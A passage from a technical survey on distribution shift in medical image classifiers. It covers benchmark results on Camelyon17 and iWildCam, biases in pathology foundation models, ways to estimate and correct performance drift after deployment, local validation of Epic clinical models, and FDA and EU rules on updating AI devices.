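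The WiSE-FT figures for iWildCam probably understate the method's performance. With $\alpha = 1$, WiSE-FT is ordinary fine-tuning, so a well-chosen $\alpha$ should do about as well. Morelli and colleagues took the scores for ordinary fine-tuning and FLYP from an earlier paper, and their own WiSE-FT experiment apparently started from a weaker fine-tuned network.

Network size can matter more than any of these methods. By the end of 2022, ordinary training of a much larger pretrained network had already reached 41.4 on iWildCam, above the table's best score of 38.1.

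### Two meanings of ERM on Camelyon17

Di Salvo and colleagues report that ERM was 94.0% accurate at the Camelyon17 test hospital. Koh and colleagues got 70.3%, and in 2026 Vadlamani and colleagues got 67.3% with nearly the same recipe as Koh's group. All three groups used the same kind of loss, but Koh's and Vadlamani's trained a whole network from random weights. Di Salvo's group trained only two small layers on top of a frozen DINOv2, a network that Meta pretrained without labels on 142 million general images.

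In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared several classifiers on top of Phikon, a frozen network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. They note that their results are not meant as standard WILDS entries because Phikon was pretrained on data from outside the benchmark.

| Network | Pretraining data | Part trained on the three hospitals | Accuracy at the test hospital |
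|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Koh and colleagues | None | Everything | 70.3% |
| Small vision transformer, Zheng and colleagues | None | Everything | 54.8% |
| DINOv2, *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* | 142 million general images | Everything | 53.1% and 69.5% (two runs) |
| DINOv2, Di Salvo and colleagues | 142 million general images | Two small layers | 94.0% |
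| Phikon, Zheng and colleagues | 40 million tissue images | Small neural network | 81.1% |
| Phikon, Zheng and colleagues | 40 million tissue images | Gaussian process, fast approximation | 84.8% |
| Phikon, Zheng and colleagues | 40 million tissue images | Gaussian process, sampled | 97.3% |

Frozen DINOv2 features did slightly better than the stain jitter and SwAV pretraining described earlier, which reached 90.5% and 91.4%. This required no knowledge of staining and no images from the test hospital. The choice of training method hardly mattered. CORAL, IRM, Group DRO, VREx and domain-adversarial training all scored between 93.5% and 94.4% on the same frozen features. These methods could change only the small layers on top, so this was not a full test of them, but domain labels evidently added little once the features were good.

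Fine-tuning all of DINOv2 gave far worse results than freezing it. In one run, the loss on held-out patches from the training hospitals fell from 0.11 to 0.04 over eight passes through the data, while the loss at the test hospital rose from 0.66 to 1.95. Even when the best version from each of the two runs was chosen using the test hospital's labels, accuracy there was only 73.2% and 86.1%. Feature distortion would produce this pattern, but the frozen and fine-tuned results come from different papers with different settings, and neither paper includes an experiment that trains the output layer first.

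The Phikon results depend heavily on the classifier. Zheng and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which predicts a patch's label from its similarity to training patches, and computed it in two ways. The fast approximation missed 30.4% of tumour patches, while the slower sampling method missed 3.1%. Yet both ranked the patches nearly perfectly, with AUCs of 99.4% for the fast method and 99.2% for the slower one. The fast method's cut-off was mainly in the wrong place, as in the example of the weaker purple dye.

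General vision-language models do much worse on such images without training on the task. The 2025 paper *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* is one of the few to test this on Camelyon17, and it reports an accuracy of 50.1% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, about the same as guessing. CLIP's worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 14.5% in that paper and 18.7% in Morelli and colleagues' table. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer general models may do better.

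### Pathology models and the hospital

Phikon is a pathology foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large collection of slides so that other researchers can build diagnostic tools on its features. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested whether the features of ten such models reflect the disease or the hospital in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*.

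They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index compares how many of these neighbours share the patch's cancer type with how many share its centre:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

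Both counts are totals over all patches. If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 come from its centre, the index is 0.75. Even features with no information about cancer type or centre would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre.

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon scored 0.84 and its successor, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, so a newer version is not always more robust. A simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with 83.0%.

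To test how this affects diagnosis, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they checked which centre the neighbours with the winning cancer type came from. By chance, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre, but with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. For example, a breast cancer patch would get the label "colon" because it resembled colon patches from the same laboratory. A tool that finds similar past cases for a pathologist could fail in the same way.

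Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 models in a benchmark called PathoROB. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for prostate cancer, the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more pretraining data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. Performance still dropped from one hospital to another after Kömen and colleagues evened out the stain colours and then corrected the features for differences between hospitals.

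Features can encode the hospital without a classifier relying on it, so these findings are compatible with Phikon's 97.3% at the Camelyon17 test hospital. A vote among neighbours uses every feature, including those that reflect the laboratory, but a trained classifier can give those features little weight. In Camelyon17-WILDS they do little to help it predict tumour, because half of the patches from every hospital show tumour. A classifier is more likely to rely on them when disease is more common at one hospital than another, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, and a pathology foundation model makes the hospital very easy to recognise. Developers who use these models therefore still need to balance their data across hospitals and test on new ones.

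### Generalisation or familiar data

Whether data are out of distribution depends on what a model was trained on. Sketches are a new domain for a network trained only on photographs, but not for CLIP, which was trained on data from the internet, where sketches are common. In the ImageNet results above, zero-shot CLIP scored 77.7% on artworks and other renditions, higher than its 68.3% on ordinary photographs. The renditions test is easier because it covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, but renditions were clearly not a new domain for CLIP.

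Researchers disagree about how much of CLIP's robustness comes from having trained on images similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They retrained CLIP without the training images that most resembled the test images, and it still did well overall, so close matches were not the main explanation.

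Their next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), reached a less favourable conclusion when they removed a whole style from the training data. They sorted images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did considerably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web data creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization, because the supposedly new domains are already in the data. The two results are compatible because removing only the closest matches to a test sketch leaves thousands of other sketches, from which a model can learn what sketches look like.

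In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) argue that the presence of similar images in the pretraining data matters less than how well the model learned them. They split the DomainBed images into two groups by how closely pretrained CLIP matched each image with its class name. Recent domain generalization methods did very well on the images that CLIP matched well, but every method struggled on the rest. This suggests that much of the recent progress on DomainBed depends on pretraining. The split measures what CLIP learned, so it does not show that the difficult images were missing from the pretraining data; some may simply be hard to recognise.

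The WILDS results suggest that having seen similar images in pretraining only partly explains these models' robustness. Zero-shot CLIP could name few of the animals in iWildCam, yet after fine-tuning, its score dropped less on new cameras than that of a ResNet-50 with the same in-distribution score. DINOv2 was pretrained mostly on images of everyday scenes, but its features still worked on lymph node tissue from a new hospital. Neither case is conclusive, because web collections may contain some wildlife-camera photographs and microscope images, and Di Salvo and colleagues did not search DINOv2's data for them.

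The reason a model works on a hospital's images matters to the hospital only when something changes that pretraining data could not have included, such as a scanner that came on the market later. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes features that suit both the old and the new data, and they suggest that pretraining can provide these features if it covered both. Testing a model on data that pretraining did not cover requires images that were collected after pretraining ended or were never public, so a benchmark whose images have been public for years cannot do this.

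## Predicting, detecting and correcting failures after deployment

A hospital that installs a model usually knows the model's accuracy on the developer's test data but has few labels for its own patients. On many datasets, the developer's figures are a good guide to which of several models will do best elsewhere. They are much less reliable for predicting how accurate the chosen model will be at a particular hospital. To estimate that, the hospital needs its own data, and even a few labels help a great deal.

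### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They trained many models on one dataset, tested each on ID and OOD data, and plotted each model's two accuracies as a point. On several datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

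The line is straight only if both axes use the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is this conversion, the trend is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

The probit scale spreads out accuracies near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, but on an ordinary axis it covers the same distance as going from 50% to 51%. Suppose models with 80% in-distribution (ID) accuracy have 60% out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and models with 90% ID accuracy have 75% OOD accuracy. For a model with 99% ID accuracy, a straight line through these two points predicts 88.5% OOD accuracy on ordinary axes and about 95% on probit axes.

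In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A newly collected version of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.88 |
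| iWildCam, networks trained from random weights | New cameras | 63 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Models above the line have what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness.

Camelyon17 is an exception because accuracy at the training hospitals correlates only weakly with accuracy at the test hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so differences between random seeds cannot explain all of it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. The correlation was also weak when Miller and colleagues added random noise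 to CIFAR-10 images.

Even a close linear fit has limited use for a single hospital, because fitting the line requires labelled data from the new distribution, and a line fitted at one hospital may not hold at the next. From these results, a developer can conclude that the more accurate of two models on familiar data is usually also the better one elsewhere, provided the task behaves like FMoW and not like Camelyon17.

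### Examples on which better models do worse

A model that relies on a spurious feature should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere. Some researchers have therefore taken accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious features rarely matter in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the averages conceal the problem. They look for it as follows:

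1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same domains and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset of a given size for which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the choice.

There are too many subsets to try every one, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

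| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
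| PACS (photographs to sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Judging by the number of patches, neither of these Camelyon17 hospitals is the official validation or test hospital.

Models with higher ID accuracy do worse on three-quarters of the X-rays, even though the correlation over all of them is strongly positive, at 0.86. Suppose the subset contains 75 of every 100 images. One model has an ID accuracy of 80% and is right on 70% of the subset and 40% of the other images, which averages 62.5%. Another has an ID accuracy of 90% and is right on 66% of the subset and 90% of the others, which averages 72%. The second model's average is 9.5 points higher because its large gain on the other images outweighs its lower accuracy on the subset.

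Hard or mislabelled images are not enough to explain these subsets. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested the examples that models most often misclassified, ID accuracy was almost unrelated to accuracy on them. On random subsets, models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate, as they are overall. The chosen examples also share some features. In the wildlife photographs, they included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while centred bobcats in daylight were among those left out. The X-ray subset had a larger share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, against 61% overall). The share of images without any finding was almost unchanged, so the models had not simply become less likely to report disease.

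The result is limited because the search for the subset uses the OOD labels, and the final check uses new models but the same images. A hospital could not have identified the subset before it had labels. The negative correlation also means only that accuracy on the subset tends to fall as ID accuracy rises, not that it is low. Still, a developer who chooses between models by their average score could be choosing one that does worse for a large group of patients, and only separate results for different groups would reveal it.

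### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy on unlabelled data is the model's average confidence. This estimate is correct if the model is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. It failed in the shape-and-colour example, where the model's average confidence at the new hospital was 89% but its accuracy was 50%.

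A common refinement sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The estimated accuracy at a new hospital is the share of its images above the same threshold. This corrects for a model that is overconfident everywhere, but it assumes that a prediction with a given confidence has the same chance of being correct at both hospitals. That assumption fails when a model relies on a misleading stain colour, because the model is just as confident at the new hospital even though it is wrong more often.

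Another approach trains two copies of a model from different random seeds and uses how often they disagree to estimate the error rate. This works when the copies make different mistakes. If both classify images by stain colour, they agree on every image at the new hospital, and the estimated accuracy is 100% when the true accuracy is 50%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to avoid shared mistakes by using an outside model, CLIP. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's as closely as possible, then average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. They base their performance estimate on how well the tested model agrees with this average.

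Across a range of image datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. With another outside model, SigLIP, they were off by 7.3 points. The outside model therefore helped little overall, and errors of this size would hide a five-point loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test Camelyon17, where CLIP would probably be of little help because it does no better than guessing without training on those images.

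### Using a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct an estimate from a large unlabelled one. Suppose a hospital has $N$ unlabelled images and $n$ labelled ones. To estimate accuracy, let $f$ be the model's confidence in its answer, and let $r$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r_i - f(x_i)\right]$$

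The first term is the average confidence on the unlabelled images $\tilde x_j$. The second subtracts the model's overconfidence on the labelled images $x_i$. In the shape-and-colour example, the first term is 89% and the second is about −39 points, so the estimate is about 50%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but a better model makes it more precise. With 100 labels and no model, the standard error of the accuracy estimate would be 5.0 points. Adding the colour model's confidence and many unlabelled images lowers it to 4.2 points, about what 143 labels alone would give. The model helps despite being badly overconfident, because it is right more often when it is more confident.

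Vadlamani and colleagues tested such estimates on the two outside hospitals in Camelyon17, although they estimated the share of patches with tumour rather than the model's accuracy. Standard versions of the method had 76% to 104% of the mean squared error of an estimate from the labels alone, so the method sometimes increased the error. They then also used the labelled patches to adapt the model's predictions to the new hospitals. They divided these patches into groups and adapted the predictions for each group using only the other groups, so that they never corrected a prediction with a label that had shaped it. The error fell to between 53% and 58% of that from the labels alone.

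The guarantee assumes that the labelled images are a random sample of the hospital's images. If a hospital has labels only for patients who had a biopsy, the correction applies to those patients and may be wrong for the rest. The labelled patches in the Camelyon17 experiment were drawn at random, but a real hospital would more likely label many patches from a few patients, which would make the estimate less precise.

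Labels can also show which individual predictions to distrust. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) builds on conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers. For a patch, the set may contain "tumour", "normal" or both, and a hospital could send patches with both answers to a pathologist.

Standard conformal prediction gives each possible label a score that is high if the model assigns the label a low probability. It then sets a threshold from the scores of the correct labels in a labelled sample. With 99 labelled patches and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For each new patch, the method outputs the set of labels that score at or below the threshold. If the labelled and new patches come from the same distribution, this set contains the correct label at least 90% of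 the time on average.

A model can meet that average and still fail completely on some of the data. If 90% of patches come from a familiar hospital and 10% from a new one, a model could reach the target by being right on every patch from the familiar hospital and wrong on every patch from the new one. Zhou and colleagues therefore use part of the labelled sample to train a second "audit" model that predicts whether the original model is right. They use its output to help determine the sets, and the rest of the labelled sample to determine the threshold.

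They tested this on Camelyon17 using 200 to 2,000 labelled patches, with 90% of patches from the hospital used for training and 10% from another. All the methods reached the 90% target overall. Standard conformal prediction missed it on patches where the original model was unreliable, while the audited versions came closer without making the prediction sets much larger. With very few labels, the audit model may be too inaccurate to help. The overall guarantee also no longer holds if the data shift again after the hospital has set the threshold.

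### Testing whether the data have changed

While they wait for labels, hospitals can watch for changes in the unlabelled data. A two-sample test compares a reference sample with a recent one and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The test can compare either the model's outputs, such as its scores, or its inputs. Images contain too many pixels for a direct comparison, so researchers first reduce each image to a list of features.

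In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested both on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts of known type by changing the mix of patients or scanners in each sample.

| Change | Detected from outputs | Detected from features |
|---|---|---|
| How common the condition is | Usually, and more often than from features | Less than half of the time on average |
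| Share of women, chest X-rays | Less than 5% of the time | 85% of the time on average with 250 images, always with 1,000 |
| Scanners, 250 mammography examinations | 25% of the time | At least 80% of the time |

The figures for the share of women come from self-supervised networks, which did best at detecting small changes. One of these networks, trained only on everyday photographs, worked well on all three kinds of medical image. Networks trained with labels could miss a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25%, probably because they had discarded details irrelevant to the task they were trained for.

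Running both tests covers more kinds of change. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. But neither test can detect pure concept shift, such as the 1997 change in the diabetes threshold, because it changes neither the inputs nor the model's outputs. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe a similar case in which centres in an international project grade the same image differently. They see no clear solution unless someone knows how the grading differs, and suggest that experts may have to relabel some of the images.

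### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A statistical test can show that a difference exists, but not whether it matters. In the earlier purple dye example, suppose the dye weakens slightly and every score falls by one point. The model's accuracy stays at 84%. With 10,000 independent patches in each sample, the average falls by five standard errors, and a test will almost certainly detect it. With 250 patches in each, the same fall is 0.8 standard errors, and the test will probably miss it.

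*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* follows eight prediction tasks in a company's supply chain from before the COVID-19 pandemic until after July 2020. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. The size of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the size of the fall.

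A model's reliance on its single most important feature, which can be measured before deployment, was a better warning sign. This reliance had a correlation of 0.83 with the fall in performance for one type of decision-tree model but only 0.43 for a neural network, and both figures are uncertain because they come from only eight tasks. Depending on this measure for medical images would therefore be risky.

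A hospital that detects a shift also needs to know its type, because the wrong correction can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues' 2024 method first estimates how common the disease is in the new data and resamples the reference data to match. If the image features no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed, and a test on the model's outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too. With 500 images, the method correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time and changes in scanner or site 89% of the time. With 1,000 images, it identified mixtures of the two 85% of the time.

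These are good results, but the method was tested on the types of shift it was designed to separate. Its estimate of prevalence is reliable only if the model's scores for diseased patients and for healthy patients are distributed much as they were before. A change in scores caused by a scanner can look like a change in prevalence, as in the earlier example of the two clinics.

### Correcting a threshold that no longer fits

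The Scottish software upgrade described earlier greatly increased the number of women that an AI system would have recalled. Such an increase can happen without any change in the AUC. Suppose a model's scores average 30 for healthy women and 55 for women with cancer, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the clinic recalls every woman who scores above 46. A new scanner then raises every score by 8.

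| Per 10,000 women, 100 with cancer | Old scanner | New scanner, same threshold | New scanner, scores corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women recalled | 543 | 2,097 | 543 |
| Cancers found | 82 | 96 | 82 |
| Share of all women recalled | About 6% | About 22% | About 6% |
| AUC | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The clinic needs to subtract 8 from each score or raise the threshold to 54, and it can work this out without knowing who has cancer.

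Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, do this by aligning the whole distribution of scores. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $s$, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for the new scanner. The corrected score is

$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{new}}(s)\right)$$

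A score at the 95th percentile of the new scanner's scores becomes the score at the 95th percentile of the reference scores. In the example, this subtracts 8 from every score.

They trained a model on British mammograms and chose a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from Hologic machines. They then tested it on images from three other makers' machines. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

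| New data | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto machines, Hungary | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Siemens machines, Britain | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GE machines, Britain | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Camelyon17 validation hospital | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Camelyon17 test hospital | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The correction largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all five datasets, but it raised their sum substantially only on the Hungarian images. On the other datasets, the gain in one measure roughly equalled the loss in the other. Restoring the balance can still matter to a clinic that has chosen its threshold to avoid too many recalls.

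The method needed images from only about 250 women screened on the new scanner, a number many screening sites see within days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that made the images sharper. The method quickly restored the balance by recalculating the correction from the previous two weeks' images. They fit a separate correction for each scanner, so an update to one does not affect the others.

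### Where alignment goes wrong

Alignment assumes that the disease is about as common in the new data as in the reference data. If it isn't, matching the distributions introduces an error. In the earlier example of the two clinics, the model flagged 18% of people at the first, where 10% were ill, and 10.8% at the second, where 1% were. The second clinic's scores needed no change, and aligning them with the first's would make the model flag 18% there too. Of every 1,000 people, 180 would be flagged and at most ten of those would be ill, so at least 170 healthy people would get a false alarm, up from 99.

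If a clinic knows the prevalence of the condition among its patients, it can resample the reference data to match before aligning the scores. Screening programmes often know this prevalence roughly, but a hospital that has just begun to receive sicker patients may not.

The second assumption is that the model still ranks patients as well as before. Alignment keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot raise the AUC. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, the model's AUC was about 89% on every mammography scanner and about 98% on the Camelyon17 data. Alignment could not have restored the AUC that Siddique and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost at the same two Camelyon17 hospitals.

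One reviewer asked how an automated procedure would avoid correcting the wrong type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues responded with an experiment in which only prevalence changed. The more it changed, the more alignment altered the scores. A large correction is therefore a useful sign of a shift, but it doesn't identify the cause. The researchers suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can check whether the patients have changed.

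### Validating models locally

Hospitals often buy prediction models along with other software. Epic, whose electronic health records had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, supplies models that estimate the risk of events such as sepsis and readmission. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of these models. The review covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

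| Epic model | Pooled AUC in independent tests | AUC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 79% | – |
| End-of-life care | 76% | Higher |
| Unplanned readmission | 70% (68–73) | 73% (73–74) |
| Sepsis | 65% (61–70) | 76–83% |
| Missed appointments | 62% | – |

The lower results are consistent with distribution shift but do not prove that it was the cause. A developer's own evaluation can be too favourable for other reasons, and the studies used different methods. Three of the five readmission studies raised significant concerns about bias, and one took place in Switzerland, with different patients and rates of disease.

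The sepsis model's pooled AUC of 65% is a poor prediction of how well it will work at any one hospital. The review attributes 99.7% of the variation in AUC to real differences between the studies rather than chance, and hospitals also used three different alarm thresholds. The review recommends local validation, and Epic agrees. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested its first generation of models. It said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers have since validated this model in four health systems.

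Local validation takes many patients because sensitivity is measured only on those who are ill. If a test includes 50 women with cancer and the model finds 40 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Where one woman in 100 has cancer, the test needs about 5,000 women to include 50 cases. A hospital can check the share of women called back for more tests with far fewer women and no labels, so it can find a wrong threshold much sooner than a loss of sensitivity.

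### Rules for replacing a model

Retraining on recent local data can correct a shift, but it can also produce a worse model. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses rules fixed in advance to decide whether to use the retrained model. Each time new data arrive, the system retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed set of patients. It then checks the following conditions in order, with the values from a test on sepsis prediction.

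| Decision on the new version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66% or more than 1.5 points below the first version's, or specificity is below 60% |
| Conditional approval | A drift score for the new data is between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of these applies |

A separate alarm goes off when the version already in use fails. In one round of the test, the old version failed on a small batch of extreme data and set off the alarm, while the new version was good enough to approve. Afdideh and colleagues regard this combination as a reason to deploy the new version sooner.

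In the last round, the system received 25,000 corrupted records. The new version's sensitivity fell to 43%, but its AUC was still 91%, compared with 92% for the first version. A rule based only on AUC would have accepted the new version. The system rejected it and also issued an alert about the old version.

These rounds were designed to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as intended, but not that they would catch real problems. A fairer test compared patients from two real hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the drift score flagged every batch from the second hospital and gave no false alarms on batches from the first. The score was less reliable with smaller batches.

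The drift score covers only changes in the inputs, so it misses concept shift. The fixed test set can miss it too, because if doctors change how they diagnose sepsis, a model that follows the old definition will still score well on the old labels. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative, and a hospital would have to derive its own from the harm that each kind of error does.

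### What regulators expect

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. Most of these devices do not learn from new data after approval. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers behind AEGIS, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that every improvement requires retraining and validation.

The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, changes within it need no new submission. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) dates the final guidance to December 2024, while Afdideh and colleagues cite a version from August 2025. Such a plan could presumably cover new thresholds for new scanners. Roschewitz and colleagues expect that regulators would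 have to agree to automatic score correction in advance and would want people to oversee it.

Separate FDA guidance from 2025 sets out expectations for monitoring a device's performance in use and checking it for bias across groups of patients, according to *ClinGuard* (2026). FDA guidance is not legally binding. The agency's database of adverse events is poorly suited to detecting distribution shift, because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review that found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

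In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting and evaluating data after a device goes on sale. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that the manufacturer's plan for doing so is part of the device's technical documentation. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, subject to transition periods. It also allows manufacturers to make changes they documented in advance without a new assessment. But the EU has no full equivalent of the American plans, and it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to require reassessment.

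Neither the American nor the European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or how much performance a model may lose. Manufacturers have to choose both and justify their choices to the regulator.
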